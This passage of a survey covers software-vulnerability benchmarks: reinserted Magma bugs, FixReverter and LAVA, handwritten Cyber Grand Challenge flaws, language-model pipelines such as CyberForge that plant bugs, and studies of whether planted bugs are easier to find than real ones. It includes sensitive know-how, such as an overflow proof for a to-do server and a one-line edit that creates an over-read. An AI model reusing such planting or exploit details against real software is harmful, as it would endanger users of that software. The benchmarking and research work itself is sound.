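Reaching the libpng bug is easy, because libpng calculates row_factor for ordinary images too. Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers ten times each for 24 hours, and on average they reached this bug after 12 seconds. Triggering it took over 21 hours on average, and that figure is an underestimate because runs that never triggered it count as 24 hours. Three of the seven fuzzers failed to trigger it in all ten runs. The number 1,431,655,765 does not appear in libpng, so a fuzzer can't copy it from the program the way it can copy the constants in most LAVA bugs. But a solver can work it out from the condition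 `row_factor == 0`. SymCC-AFL, which combines a fuzzer with symbolic execution, was the fastest of the seven to trigger the bug, at about 15 hours.

Whether a fuzzer detects the bug after triggering it depends on the processor. On the x86 processors that Hazimeh and colleagues used, dividing a whole number by zero crashes the program. On most ARM processors, the same division gives 0 and the program continues, so a fuzzer without a suitable sanitizer could trigger the bug without detecting it.

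For some bugs, detection is the hardest part. Another libpng bug in Magma, AAH003, makes the library report two different sizes for an image's color table. The seven fuzzers triggered it within 24 seconds on average. But neither size breaks a rule that a sanitizer could check, so no fuzzer can detect the bug unless someone specifies the correct size.

To measure detection separately, testers can set Magma to crash the program whenever a canary's condition is true. The fuzzer saves the input as it would for any other crash. Afterwards, the testers run the saved inputs on a copy of the program that has a sanitizer but no artificial crashes, and count how many bugs are still detected.

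Another reason a bug may count as triggered without causing a crash, according to HexHive, is that developers often make fixes stricter than necessary, and Magma takes its trigger conditions from those fixes. Suppose a buffer holds 256 bytes and the developers, to be safe, reject any length over 200. A length of 230 would satisfy Magma's condition even though the program never writes outside the buffer. So "triggered" in Magma's results sometimes means only that an input broke the rule the fix introduced.

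### Size and upkeep

Version 1.2 of Magma, from 2021, added the programming language Lua and the audio library libsndfile, bringing the total to 138 bugs in nine programs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the time the maintainers prepared version 1.3 in 2025, the programs had changed so much that 57 of the 138 bugs no longer applied. The maintainers repaired most of these and retired 11, which left 127. They also counted 246 new public vulnerabilities in the nine programs since version 1.2, so there are many newer bugs to add.

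The maintainers tested version 1.3 with three fuzzers for 24 hours. The results are similar to those from 2020.

| | Version 1.0 (2020) | Version 1.3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 7 | 9 |
| Bugs | 118 | 127 |
| Fuzzers | 7 | 3 |
| Reached in 24 hours | 74 (63%) | 77 (61%) |
| Triggered in 24 hours | 43 (36%) | 43 (34%) |
| Most bugs triggered by one fuzzer | 37 | 40 |

In 2025, AFL++ triggered 40 of the 43 bugs that the fuzzers triggered between them, while Honggfuzz triggered 28 and libFuzzer 10. The rankings can depend heavily on how long the fuzzers run. In 2020, Honggfuzz triggered bugs faster than the other fuzzers on the first day, but in week-long runs, an AFL variant, MOPT-AFL, overtook it by triggering 11 further bugs, none of which Honggfuzz found.

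*The Impact of Magma* also gives separate results for "57 bugs that were ported from older versions", of which the fuzzers reached 91% and triggered 34%. It isn't clear which bugs these are. If they are the 57 that no longer applied, and the 11 retired bugs were among them, only 46 should have been left to test.

### When the surrounding code has changed

The main objection to forward-porting is that undoing a fix may not bring the bug back. Other code may have changed since the fix, and a newer check may stop the dangerous input before it reaches the bug. Magma's developers acknowledged this from the start. They inserted bugs without first having inputs that trigger them, because writing such inputs by hand is slow and requires detailed knowledge of the program. They then collected triggering inputs, called proofs of vulnerability, from public bug reports and their fuzzing runs. In 2020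 they had proofs for 54 of the 118 bugs.

A bug that no input can trigger has little effect on a ranking of fuzzers, since they all miss it, but it makes recall uncertain, as with EvilCoder's edits. The fuzzers triggered 43 bugs in 2020, which was 36% of all the bugs in Magma but 80% of those with a proof. True recall is probably somewhere in between, because most of the proofs came from fuzzing, so the bugs with proofs are skewed toward those that fuzzers can find.

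Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*. They selected 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities for which they could find a public input that triggers the bug in the original program but not after the fix. They then undid each fix by hand in several versions of the program and ran the input. In versions from around the time of Magma's release or of the fix, the inputs triggered 24 of the 32 bugs. In the latest versions, mostly from 2024, they triggered only 17.

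The other 15 failed. Three of the edits stopped the program from compiling. In two cases, developers had removed the tool that the triggering input was made for. In the remaining ten, the program processed the input without any sign of the bug.

Riom and colleagues then searched each program's history for the changes responsible and undid those as well. They gave up on a bug if it required undoing more than four further changes, or if the edits became too large. This brought back another nine bugs, bringing the total to 26 of 32. One bug in the image library libTIFF had stopped working only because developers had added "_p" to a variable's name. A bug in libxml2, which reads XML files, was harder to bring back because they had to remove both the original fix, which was a quick workaround, and a proper check for the end of the input that developers had added later.

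An earlier version of the paper, *In the Magma chamber* (2025), lists 33 code changes that interfered with restoring bugs. Eighteen added or improved checks on the input or changed how the program processes it, and six renamed a variable or changed its type. Finding and undoing the 33 changes took over a year, and identifying a single one could take up to a week. By comparison, the two undergraduates who added over 60 bugs to Magma spent under 1.8 hours per bug, but they did not have to prove that their bugs worked, and they were porting to the versions that were current at the time.

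Undoing more code makes the result less like the current program. *In the Magma chamber* reports that two of the Lua bugs could not be put into the same copy because bringing back one interfered with the other. One of these bugs also made most of Lua's own tests fail, and I would not call a program in that condition a current version of Lua. Seven of libpng's 32 tests failed with the division bug and one other in place, but this is less worrying because developers had added those tests along with the fix.

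These results do not establish exactly what share of Magma's bugs are impossible to trigger. Riom and colleagues tried one input per bug, and a different input might trigger some of the bugs that theirs did not. But they chose bugs that already had a working public input, and those may be easier to trigger than the rest. A thesis, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, had much less success. Of 22 vulnerabilities in the latest versions of three libraries, only one could be triggered and two could be reached. That is far below what the maintainers found in their own runs, so the outcome seems to depend a lot on which bugs and versions are chosen and how much work goes into each.

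HexHive argues that a bug that no longer causes a crash can still be a useful test, because the fuzzer has to satisfy the same complicated conditions to trigger it. This is reasonable for bugs whose conditions an input can still satisfy, but not for those whose conditions have become impossible. For the latter, the maintainers cite the 2025 results as evidence that the updated bugs are "still meaningful and reachable". However, the fuzzers reached 34 of the 127 bugs without triggering them and never reached another 50, and we can't tell from the results which of these 84 are very hard to trigger and which are impossible.

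A triggering input for every bug would prove that each one can be triggered. Vaccino, Liu and Payer report in *Maintaining Magma* that they had finished seven such inputs and were working on five more. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Maintaining Magma* describes the same project and adds that it removes bugs that turn out to be impossible to trigger. Magma 1.3 has a mode for building up a central collection of triggering inputs. Until that collection is complete, a tester who wants to measure recall should count only the bugs with a known triggering input, though these may be the easier ones.

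### Undoing fixes automatically

HexHive estimated that automating Magma's method would take five to ten person-years of research, and that people would still have to check the results. That estimate looks dated now that language models can do much of the rebuilding of old vulnerabilities, as in the pipeline by Yang and colleagues. Not requiring a particular old bug also avoids most of the difficulty.

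Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (*FixReverter*, 2022) studied 814 public vulnerabilities, spending ten minutes on each, and found that 170 of the fixes followed at least one of three patterns (ten followed two). Their tool searches a program for code that looks like one of these fixes and undoes it.

| Pattern | What the fix adds | How FixReverter undoes it | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional abort | A check that leaves a function or loop if a value is unsafe | Deletes the check | 155 |
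| Conditional execute | An extra condition for running a piece of code | Drops the condition | 9 |
| Conditional assign | A correction to an unsafe value | Deletes the correction | 16 |

A fix in the file-compression library libarchive follows the third pattern. The library writes `s` bytes of data, and the fix added the line `if (s > max_write) s = max_write;`, which limits `s` to the largest safe amount. Without this line, a large enough `s` can make the library write outside its memory.

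Many checks of this form have no effect on security, so FixReverter analyzes the program before deleting one. It confirms that the program could reach the check from its start and that the checked value could later affect a memory access. After planting the bugs, it runs the program on the fuzzer's starting inputs and discards any bugs they trigger. The analysis tends to include too many candidates, so some remaining bugs may be impossible to trigger.

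Zhang and colleagues planted nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs this way and ran five fuzzers on them. According to Riom and colleagues, the fuzzers reached 24% of the bugs and triggered 8%. Only 219 bugs, under 3%, caused a crash on their own. Most of the gap between 8% and 3% probably comes from inputs that would have failed a deleted check but did no visible damage without it.

The fuzzers also found 221 combinations of bugs that caused a crash only together. This can happen, for example, when two checks protect the same value. Either check alone stops the dangerous input, so only deleting both creates a bug. Combinations like these make it difficult to count a program's bugs, and therefore to calculate a tool's recall. If a tool reports one of the two missing checks, it is unclear whether that should count as a whole bug, part of one or none.

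### Real mistakes and imitations

Magma's bugs arose during real software development. LAVA would not produce a bug like the one in libpng, for example, which comes from a calculation that the library needs and that works correctly for nearly every image.

The program around the bugs is artificial. Magma's first copy of libxml2 combined 18 old bugs with later code, a mix that no release ever shipped. HexHive also chose which bugs to include, giving priority to recent reports and those marked critical. All of the bugs are public, so a language model may remember the published fixes.

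Unlike Magma's bugs, FixReverter's may never have existed in the program. The tool recognizes code that looks like a fix, but the developers may have included the check from the beginning. FixReverter's bugs, like EvilCoder's, still look more natural than LAVA's, but they cover a narrow range. The libpng division bug, for instance, fits none of the three patterns because its fix adds no check, and the same is true of 79% of the fixes that Zhang and colleagues studied.

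## How do people and language models write bugs to plant?

Tools like LAVA and FixReverter produce the same few patterns of bug. A person or a language model can instead write a bug that suits a particular program, such as a wrong calculation or a gap in the rules for who may log in. Someone then has to confirm that the bug is a vulnerability.

### Writing a flaw by hand

Experts who plant bugs by hand usually start by choosing a type of flaw, often from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They then find or write code where that flaw would be plausible, and supply a proof of vulnerability and a fix.

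In *ACES Phase I* (2021), the security company Cromulence describes 25 programs it wrote this way for DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of them, Union, is a small web server for to-do lists. Each request to Union includes the length of its text, and Union reads that many bytes, up to a limit of 4,096, into a buffer that holds only 2,048. The proof is a request with 2,088 filler bytes followed by an address. The text runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the stored address of the code to run next. The fix lowers the limit to 2,047. Programmers often make mistakes like this because each of the two numbers looks reasonable on its own.

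### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest for fully automatic systems that find, prove and fix vulnerabilities. In the qualifier in June 2015, teams had 24 hours for 131 programs. In the final in August 2016, seven systems competed over 82 programs. The organizers hired several teams of experts to write new programs with flaws in them, rather than planting bugs in existing software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* contains 250 of these programs.

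Each program was a network service, such as one for transferring files, and had at least one memory-corruption flaw that an attacker could trigger remotely. The rules in the Cyber Grand Challenge's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* banned real network protocols and severely restricted sharing code between programs, so knowing existing software or having analyzed another program in the contest was little help.

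For every flaw, the author had to state its CWE type, explain what would make it hard for automatic tools, and rate it easy, medium or hard to discover, prove and fix. The author also had to supply at least one proof of vulnerability and a generator that could produce a million different tests of the program's normal behavior.

Authors wrote the vulnerable and the fixed version in the same source files and marked the lines that differ. In an example from the Cyber Grand Challenge's *Building a Challenge Binary*, the vulnerable version uses `gets`, which copies a line of input into a buffer without limiting its length, and the fixed version uses `fgets`, which limits it. In an automatic check, both versions had to pass all the tests of normal behavior, and every proof had to crash the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Passing this check shows that the flaw exists, that those tests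 don't reveal it, and that the marked lines cause it.

To score in the final, a competitor's proof had to either take control of the address of the next instruction and one other value in the processor, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. Crashes that an attacker could not use for anything else did not score.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that the competing systems also found and fixed flaws that the programs' writers had not intended. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), published a few days before the final, was therefore too optimistic in claiming "very high confidence" that all the bugs in these programs were known. It gave this as the reason they were better test material than open source projects with added bugs.

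Teams of analysts, some using experimental software, tried to break 15 of Cromulence's later programs and submitted 26 acceptable proofs. Only 15 of the proofs used the flaw that the author had planted. In a program called Channing, for instance, several teams found that they could log in with a username that did not exist. Writing the whole program for a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the author knows every flaw in it.

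Cromulence had already run the fuzzer AFL on its programs and fixed the vulnerabilities AFL found, so that only harder ones would remain. This makes sense if the aim is to encourage new methods. But it puts fuzzers at a disadvantage, so bugs prepared this way don't allow a fair comparison between fuzzers and other tools.

Handwritten bugs resemble organic ones more closely than LAVA's do. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* examined the fixed values that an input must match to reach a bug. In LAVA-M, 92% of them were four-byte whole numbers, compared with 21.5% in the handwritten Cyber Grand Challenge programs and 17% in real programs. The contest's programs had simpler logic than real ones, though, with an average complexity score of 5.2 against 8.1. Out-of-bounds writes also made up 38% of the contest's bugs but only 3% of real memory-corruption vulnerabilities.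 Some of that gap may come from labeling, since many buffer overflows are also out-of-bounds writes.

Writing entire programs is slow. Cromulence wrote and tested its 25 programs in a phase that ran from January 2019 to August 2020. For the next phase, the company planned to also add flaws to existing open source applications. The organizers of DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge created their flaws this way.

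### Asking a language model for a flaw

A language model can do most of the same work much faster. A typical pipeline picks a place in a program and prompts the model for a small edit that creates a specific type of flaw there. It then checks that the program still builds and passes its tests, that some input triggers the flaw, and that the same input does no harm in the original program. The last check ensures that the input isn't triggering a bug that was already there.

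*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that does all of this for whole C and C++ projects. It uses Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, as an agent that can run commands. The host programs come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open source software, which provides build instructions and harnesses for each project. A project qualified only if all its tests passed in five separate runs on the original code. A hundred projects qualified, and 80 of them ended up with at least one planted bug.

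CyberForge chooses where to plant bugs in two ways, one of which is guided by a fuzzer. This method starts with functions that the existing harnesses can reach and gives priority to those that process input directly, have a safety check close to the operation it protects, and have few earlier checks that would stop a malformed file. CyberForge gives the model the exact location, the type of flaw and the input format, and the model weakens the safety check with one small edit. The model may not add branches or change a second file. If the program then fails to build or fails a test, the model tries again. To find an input that triggers the bug, the model writes a script, and a fuzzer also runs for 90 seconds from suitable starting files.

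The agentic route can also use code that no harness reaches. CyberForge looks for functions similar to ones that once had a public vulnerability, and shows the model the old function before and after its fix. It also uses agents, each specializing in one family of flaws, to explore the code and suggest places to plant a bug. After the edit, one agent traces the data backward from the changed code to see whether outside input can reach it, and another writes the proof. A sanitizer or other evidence must show that the planted flaw caused the failure. If the proof keeps failing, the model plants a new flaw.

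In Guetzli, Google's tool for compressing JPEG images, a model using the fuzzer-guided route created a vulnerability by deleting a single line. JPEG files store information such as camera settings in segments, each of which begins with its length. Guetzli first checked that this length was between 2 and 65,535, as the format requires, and then that the file contained that many bytes. The model removed the second check. The triggering file is 504 bytes long but gives a segment length of 65,535, so Guetzli reads 65,035 bytes past the end of the file's data. Ordinary images don't reveal the bug, which is the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed, because their segment lengths are correct.

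CyberForge made 16,172 attempts and kept 1,034 bugs, or 6.4%. The bugs cover 63 CWE types, but 57% of them are out-of-bounds reads, off-by-one errors, null pointer errors or copies without a size check. Only two involve incorrect authorization.

Lbath and colleagues also ran the agentic route with parts of it switched off:

| Set-up | Builds and passes tests | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no extra help | 68.2% | 0% |
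| With data tracing only | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With retries only | 77.6% | 3.5% |
| Full agentic route | 77.6% | 7.5% |

In both routes, edits failed most often because the proof never triggered the flaw. Some of the discarded flaws may have been too hard for Gemma to trigger, so the bugs that were kept, like the Magma bugs with known proofs, are probably the easier ones. For 421 of the 1,034 bugs, the proof is an input that the fuzzer found, so these bugs would be a poor test of other fuzzers. The bugs for which Gemma had to write a proof may be harder for a tool under test, since the tool, unlike Gemma, would not know where the flaw was.

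The collection cost $253 in electricity, or about 25 cents per bug. At a commercial provider's prices, each bug would have cost 42 cents. Lbath and colleagues put the cost of automatically rebuilding a public vulnerability at $0.87 in one earlier project and $2.77 in another. None of these figures includes the researchers' time.

As evidence that their edits were realistic, they compared them with the patches for 300 real vulnerabilities. They measured the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the number of functions changed, the gap was 0.165, smaller than the 0.190 between two sets of real patches. The gap was larger than between the real sets for the number of files (0.123 against 0.065) and the number of separate blocks of code (0.243 against 0.205). These numbers describe the size and spread of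 an edit, but a small edit can create an obvious bug or one that is very hard to find.

### What happens without the checks

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) uses a Java dataset that shows how many candidate bugs a strict check can remove. CodeBERT, an early language model for code, generated thousands of candidates meant to imitate known vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability came with tests that fail when it is present, and only about 4% of the candidates made the same tests fail with the same error messages.

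In one example, CodeBERT broke a fix that stops attackers from using ".." in a web address to reach a restricted directory. The fixed program inserts a value into the address and then checks the finished address for "." or "..". CodeBERT changed one word so that the program checks the name of the inserted parameter instead of the address, which lets the attack through.

The other 96% were not necessarily harmless, since a change failed as an imitation if it differed from one particular vulnerability. In an earlier experiment with 45 vulnerabilities, *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, 2023) found that 3.9% of the changes mimicked a vulnerability, while 16.6% failed at least one of the same tests as the vulnerability. The successful imitations also lack variety. Garg and Degiovanni had 41 of them for 15 real vulnerabilities, and 28 of the 41 imitate just four of those vulnerabilities.

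Repetition was an even bigger problem in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues, 2026), which planted flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. One small model judged which of 49 types of flaw would fit each of 14 contracts, and another made the edits, with ten tries per combination. The 997 results included only 193 different versions, and 32 of those passed the checks, which were mostly manual. The hardest requirement to meet was that the contract should otherwise behave as before. Today's best models would probably do better on that, but asking any model repeatedly for the same flaw in the same place is likely to produce many near-copies.

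If nobody checks that the bugs were successfully planted, a failure to plant one can look like a failure to detect it, as with EvilCoder's edits. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite source files to contain one, three, five or nine types of flaw, then asked several models to list the types in each file. In C, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the types in files with one flaw but 46% in files with nine. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop after finding a few problems.

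That may be true, but the method they describe has no step that compiles or runs the rewritten files. Fitting nine flaws into one file is also harder than fitting in one, so a larger share of the flaws in the nine-flaw files may not work. The fall from 94% to 46% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much worse the models do when a file has more flaws.

### Planted bugs as training tasks

Lbath and colleagues built CyberForge mainly to train AI systems rather than test them. Researchers already train coding agents on planted bugs, but mostly on ordinary errors, which are easier to confirm. An ordinary error counts if it makes one of the program's tests fail, whereas a program with a planted vulnerability must pass all its tests and still let an attacker trigger the vulnerability.

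In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single agent learns both to plant ordinary bugs and to repair them. Training on both tasks worked better than training only on repairing bugs from earlier runs, because that supply of bugs did not change as the agent improved. Training only on planting bugs made the agent worse at repair. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models to plant and repair bugs, and gives the same repair tasks to a third model that does not change during training. Similar methods might keep planted vulnerabilities hard to find as detection tools improve.

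Lbath and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on recordings of successful repairs of CyberForge's bugs. On a test with 150 real vulnerabilities, its repair rate rose from 58.0% to 64.7% when it learned from its own repairs, and to 72.7% when it learned from those of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Training on planted bugs therefore helped the model fix real ones, though the task was to fix known vulnerabilities, not to find unknown ones. Some of the benefit may come from better work habits. After training, a smaller Gemma model tested its edits on 83% of the tasks, up from 21%, but was no more successful on the tasks where it did so.

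### The four kinds of planted bug compared

Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024), in *HyperPUT*, classify test collections by where the bugs and programs come from. They count the Cyber Grand Challenge's programs as organic because people wrote them, though nobody used them for real work. Their own tool generates both the program and the bug. It starts with a line that fails and wraps conditions and loops around it. This method can place bugs at any depth but doesn't guarantee that they resemble real ones.

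The table covers the more common case of bugs in programs that people wrote.

| | Generated by a tool | Reinserted | Handwritten | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low; 16 to 542 seconds of computing per attempt with LAVA | Moderate; under 1.8 hours of work per bug for Magma's student contributors, and far more to confirm that old bugs still work | High, especially if the program is new too | Low; 25 to 42 cents per bug in CyberForge |
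| Variety | Low; mostly one kind of flaw and a few kinds of trigger | As wide as the record of fixed bugs | Wide, but limited by the authors' time | Wide in principle; mostly common memory errors in CyberForge |
| Proof that the bug can be triggered | Yes for LAVA's standard bugs; no for EvilCoder's | For some; 54 of Magma's 118 bugs in 2020 | Yes, if the rules require it | Yes in CyberForge, which discards about 94% of attempts; not in Pushkar and colleagues' files |
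| Freshness | New bugs for every test, but in familiar patterns | None; the bugs and their fixes are public | Good until someone publishes them | New bugs for every test |

Fresh bugs from a language model can still distort results, even if no stylistic traces reveal their origin. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that the model writing the bugs may share biases with the model under test. For example, a model that rarely considers overflows in a size calculation will seldom plant one like libpng's. A related model with the same weakness would then score highly without being tested on such a bug. The paper recommends using a mix of models, training data and tools to write the bugs. All of CyberForge's bugs came from Gemma 4 31B.

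## Are planted bugs easier to find than real ones?

Fuzzers have usually found planted bugs much more easily than organic bugs in the same programs. Part of the difference comes from where tools like LAVA put their bugs. The rest comes from how researchers set up the comparison and from earlier testing that had already removed the easy organic bugs. There is less evidence on AI models, and the best-controlled study of them is about hardware designs, not security flaws.

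In 2018, Klees and colleagues warned that LAVA-M's bugs may not resemble naturally occurring ones, and that good results on the Cyber Grand Challenge's programs may not carry over to other software. Those programs averaged only 1,774 lines, and many used simple text-based protocols. Klees and colleagues also doubted that people who write insecure code on purpose make the same mistakes as developers at work. They knew of no independent study of how realistic either collection was, and leaned toward using real programs with known bugs. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues likewise warned that synthetic vulnerabilities may not test whether AI models can find real ones.

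Critics who call planted bugs shallow can mean any of three things:

- The bug is close to commonly run code, so a fuzzer gets there quickly.
- The bug has a simple trigger, such as a comparison with one fixed number.
- A reader can understand the bug from a few lines of code.

A bug can have one of these properties without the others. According to *SWE-Test* (2026), fuzzers had run the faulty line behind FFmpeg's 16-year-old slice bug more than five million times. The bug is therefore in commonly run code, but almost no video triggers it, and to spot the bug a reader has to know what 65,535 means in FFmpeg's table. A typical LAVA bug is also close to commonly run code and has a rare trigger, but anyone who reads the code can see the odd comparison.

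### How quickly fuzzers found each kind of bug

In 2021, Bundt and colleagues compared planted bugs with organic ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, four from LAVA-M and 16 from the Rode0day competition, using about 733,000 hours of processor time. Most runs lasted 24 hours, but one experiment ran for seven days and another for 28. They measured a bug's difficulty by the median time the fuzzers took to find it.

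| Kind of bug | Median time to find |
|---|---|
| LAVA-M, easier programs | 1 minute |
| Rode0day, easier programs | 4 minutes |
| Rode0day, harder programs | About 3 hours |
| Handwritten | Similar to the newer LAVA bugs |
| Apocalypse | Longer, but there were only four bugs |
| LAVA's coverage bugs | Fuzzers found only one of 97 |
| Organic | Fuzzers found none of at least 50 |

Three hours is still a small part of a normal fuzzing run. In the Rode0day programs, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs in at least one experiment. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were coverage bugs, which may be impossible to trigger.

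A bug's difficulty also depended heavily on the fuzzer. One planted bug in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, has a trigger that combines three values from the input. Angora, which tracks how input bytes affect the program's decisions, typically found it in 100 seconds. QSYM, which uses symbolic execution, took over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days.

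The Rode0day programs `file`, tcpdump and SQLite also had organic bugs that others had publicly reported. Bundt and colleagues expected the fuzzers to find some of these.

| | file | tcpdump | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 72 | 76 | 56 |
| Planted bugs found | 72 | 59 | 24 |
| Reported organic bugs | 4 | 28 | 18 |
| Organic bugs with a public triggering input | 4 | 17 | 14 |
| Organic bugs found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

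In these three programs, the fuzzers found 76% of the planted bugs and none of the organic ones. Other researchers had found the organic bugs in `file` and SQLite with their own fuzzers, so fuzzing can find bugs like these.

### Distance from the main path

Bundt and colleagues thought the difference might come from where the bugs are. They treated each program as a network of blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches, and counted the steps between blocks. They defined the main path as the steps that fuzzers typically discovered in under an hour. After about an hour, fuzzers gained new coverage much more slowly.

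Of the 204 planted bugs in the three programs, 172 were at most one step away from the main path, including all 72 in `file`. This follows from LAVA's use of a sample input. The organic bugs seemed farther away. Bundt and colleagues examined two in `file` by hand and found that a fuzzer would have to get through at least two functions outside the main path to trigger them.

The other 32 planted bugs were farther from the main path, up to about 200 steps in SQLite. The fuzzers missed 32 of SQLite's 56 planted bugs. These may be the same 32, though the matching numbers don't prove it. If they are, fuzzers have trouble with distant bugs even when the bugs are planted, which supports Bundt and colleagues' explanation.

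Distance matters because new coverage becomes more and more expensive. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two fuzzers on almost 300 open source programs, using over four years of processor time. They found that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more time to find. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find but new ones become harder and harder to get. Similarly, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time:

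coverage after t hours = a + b × ln(t)

With a curve like this, each equal gain in coverage multiplies the total time by the same factor. If a fuzzer discovers 1,000 new steps in its second hour, it needs two more hours for the next 1,000, four more for the 1,000 after that, and so on. Adding 10,000 steps to what it had after the first hour takes 1,024 hours in total, or about six weeks.

However, these findings describe a fuzzer's overall progress, and the effort needed to reach one particular bug can be very different. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves every input that gets it a step further, so it can get through a long series of easy checks quickly. For example, suppose a bug is behind 20 checks, and a random change to the input has a 1 in 256 chance of passing each one. The fuzzer needs about 20 × 256 = 5,120 tries to pass them all. A bug that is only one step away but requires an exact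 four-byte value takes billions of random tries.

Fuzzers can reach nearly all the code that a bug's triggering input runs and still miss the bug, as happened with two organic bugs in `file`. The known triggering inputs for these bugs run 1,831 blocks, and the fuzzers reached all but 13. A comparison of text in the input stopped them from triggering the bugs, an obstacle much like LAVA's own triggers. In SQLite, the fuzzers missed 3,507 of the 10,454 blocks that the triggering inputs run, so the main problem there was probably reaching the code.

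### Why the fuzzers found no organic bugs

Most of the 50 organic bugs were not a fair test. Bundt and colleagues ran the programs without a memory sanitizer because LAVA's bugs crash a program even without one. But most of the organic bugs are visible only with a sanitizer, so a fuzzer could have triggered some of them without detecting them. Bundt and colleagues could have checked for this by rerunning the fuzzers' saved inputs on a copy with a sanitizer, but they do not describe doing so.

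All 17 organic bugs examined in tcpdump were in code that runs only with certain command-line options. The fuzzers used the competition's options instead, so no input could have triggered these bugs.

In `file`, only two of the four organic bugs could be detected without a sanitizer. Some of SQLite's may have been detectable too, but the paper gives no number. This makes the fuzzers' failure to find any of the 50 bugs much weaker evidence of low recall. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their recall on such bugs would be about 7% if all 50 were detectable, but 84% if only two were.

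Later results also make the organic bugs look less difficult. Bundt and colleagues mention in a footnote that much improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz found three of the four organic bugs in `file`, though only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run. In 2020, fuzzers triggered over a third of the organic bugs reinserted in Magma within a day, in a test that counted a bug as triggered even if the program didn't crash.

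Another reason for the difference is that programs like `file` had been through years of fuzzing, which tends to remove the easiest bugs first. Suppose developers introduce 100 bugs into a program, and a fuzzer can find 80 of them within a day. After the developers fix those 80, only the 20 hard ones remain. If testers then plant 100 new bugs of the same kinds as the original 100, a day of fuzzing will find 80 of the planted bugs and none of the organic ones. The planted bugs are realistic, but on average they are much easier to find than the organic bugs that remain.

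In Klees and colleagues' tests on cxxfilt, real bugs varied greatly in how easy they were to find. Every run found the same three bugs, each of which accounted for more than 10,000 crashing inputs. No run found all nine bugs, and one of the rarest accounted for only two inputs. Google's fuzzer test suite, a collection of real programs with known bugs, is easy because its harnesses and starting files mostly let fuzzers find the bugs within minutes.

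Whether planted bugs are too easy to find therefore depends on which real bugs they are meant to represent. They may be a reasonable stand-in for the bugs in new, untested code. They are probably too easy to represent zero-days in well-tested software, unless testers choose planted bugs that are as hard to find as the bugs that remain in it.

The remaining bugs are hard for the tools that have already searched the program, but they may be easy for other tools. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg bug that fuzzers had missed. For an AI system that reads the code, a bug's distance from the main path may matter much less than how much of the program the system has to understand to find it.

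### Do realistic triggers make bugs harder?

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) found that making LAVA's triggers more realistic can make the bugs easier to find. It examined the conditions an input has to meet to reach each of 80 real vulnerabilities. About half of the fixed values the input had to match were single characters, which a fuzzer can guess far more quickly than the four-byte numbers LAVA tends to use.

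In another way, the real conditions were harder. In 61.8% of cases, the program had transformed the input before checking it, for example by converting it to another type or doing arithmetic on it. This was true of 40% of the Cyber Grand Challenge's bugs, 8% of Rode0day's and none of LAVA-M's. A fuzzer can't satisfy such a condition by simply copying the expected value into the file.

The researchers then modified base64, one of the LAVA-M programs, and ran AFL on each version five times for five hours. When they used a realistic mix of values to match, AFL found the bugs much more easily. When they added transformations, AFL found no bugs, but it had found so few of the original ones that the difference was not significant (p = 0.212). With both changes, AFL still did significantly better than on the original (p = 0.005).

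These results cover only one program and one fuzzer, and they overstate the number of bugs because they count crashing inputs that AFL considered distinct. But they show that LAVA-M's triggers were not too easy for a basic fuzzer. The triggers are easy mainly for tools that can copy constants out of the program or calculate the right value.

The study also points out that reaching the faulty code is often not enough to trigger a real bug, because the program has to be in a particular state. In its example, a vulnerability from 2009, a program copies text into a 128-character buffer, which does damage only if the text is too long. LAVA-M's bugs require no particular state beyond the matching value. But requiring a particular state does not necessarily make a bug harder to find, since a very large number of inputs contain text that is too long for the buffer.

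### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoided many of these problems by comparing real and planted bugs in the same designs. The circuit designs were short and written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A model received a specification and one version of a design and had to judge whether the design was correct without running it.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug and a version with a planted one. Each planted bug was a simple mutation, a single small change to the correct version such as replacing one operator with another or reversing a comparison. Twelve models judged every version, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice because it ran with and without extended thinking.

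| | Real bugs | Simple mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy designs judged | 504 | 504 |
| Bugs missed | 28 (5.6%) | 9 (1.8%) |
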